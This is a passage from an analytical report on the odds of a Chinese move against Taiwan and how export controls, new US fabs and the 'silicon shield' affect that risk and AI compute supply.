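| Manifold, at the same time | Before 2030 | 37% | About 11% |
| About 800 forecasters cited by McGuire and Ottinger, probably in 2025 | Within ten years | 37% | 4.5% |
| McGuire's own estimate | Within ten years | 25% | 2.8% |

The LessWrong post called the 22% a bit high, and its author had bet against it. Manifold's traders use play money, which gives them less reason to correct a mistaken price. These questions are also about an invasion, so a blockade alone might not count. *Trump-Xi Meeting Prediction Market Odds At 2%* (Francis, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026, Polymarket traders gave about a 2% chance to a "Taiwan endorsement" in connection with a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. That bet is about diplomacy and does not measure the risk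 of war.

Even the lower odds make Taiwan a large part of the overall risk to progress. A 25% chance of a 20-month delay is an expected delay of five months over ten years, and a 37% chance of a five-year delay is an expected delay of 22 months. All the annual figures are well above 1.3%, the level at which a mature network of overseas TSMC fabs might be worth its extra cost, counting the losses of TSMC's customers.

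### Do controls and new fabs make a war more likely?

People have called Taiwan's chip industry its "silicon shield" since about 2000. The idea is that China will not attack because it needs the chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) extends the idea to the rest of the supply chain and suggests that a Dutch lithography machine might do more than aircraft carriers to deter a war.

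*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls weaken the shield, because a country that can't buy Taiwan's best chips has less to lose if the fabs stop. If China's leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they might even want the fabs to stop. New American fabs could add to the danger for a few years. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect the United States to remain dependent on Taiwan until at least 2030, so China would do the most damage to American AI by acting before then.

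That argument holds only if China would gain more than it loses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports this premise, judging that an invasion would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI. The LessWrong post treats this as less certain, because China also relies on chips from Taiwan, some of them smuggled, and the United States would still have its Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make.

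Both could be right, depending on whether we compare new chips or chips already in use. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that Huawei's production capacity will be 2.2% of Nvidia's in 2027. If a war cut Nvidia's output to 15% of its former level and left Huawei's unchanged, that ratio would rise to about 15%. But the United States already has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and most of it would keep running. At that rate, China would need many years to catch up.

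AI could still become a motive for war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent rounds, computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan and led the Chinese military to seize TSMC's fabs. This shows that informed players can see a reason to attack, but it is weak evidence of how likely an attack is. Because the game is about an AI race, its players may pay more attention to chips than China's leaders do.

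Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves think politics will matter most. The Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification, and Xi has told the military to be ready to invade by 2027, though that doesn't mean he has decided to invade. China's economy is weak, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its military. Relaxing export controls would restore only some of the shield, because China's government has been delaying chip imports.

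If new fabs meant the United States no longer needed Taiwan's chips, it would have one less reason to defend the island, and China might find an attack less risky. But dependence has its own dangers, as Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. On balance, controls and new fabs probably raise the risk of conflict a little in the late 2020s, while America still depends heavily on Taiwan and China has less access to its best chips. Building packaging plants in America sooner would shorten that period.
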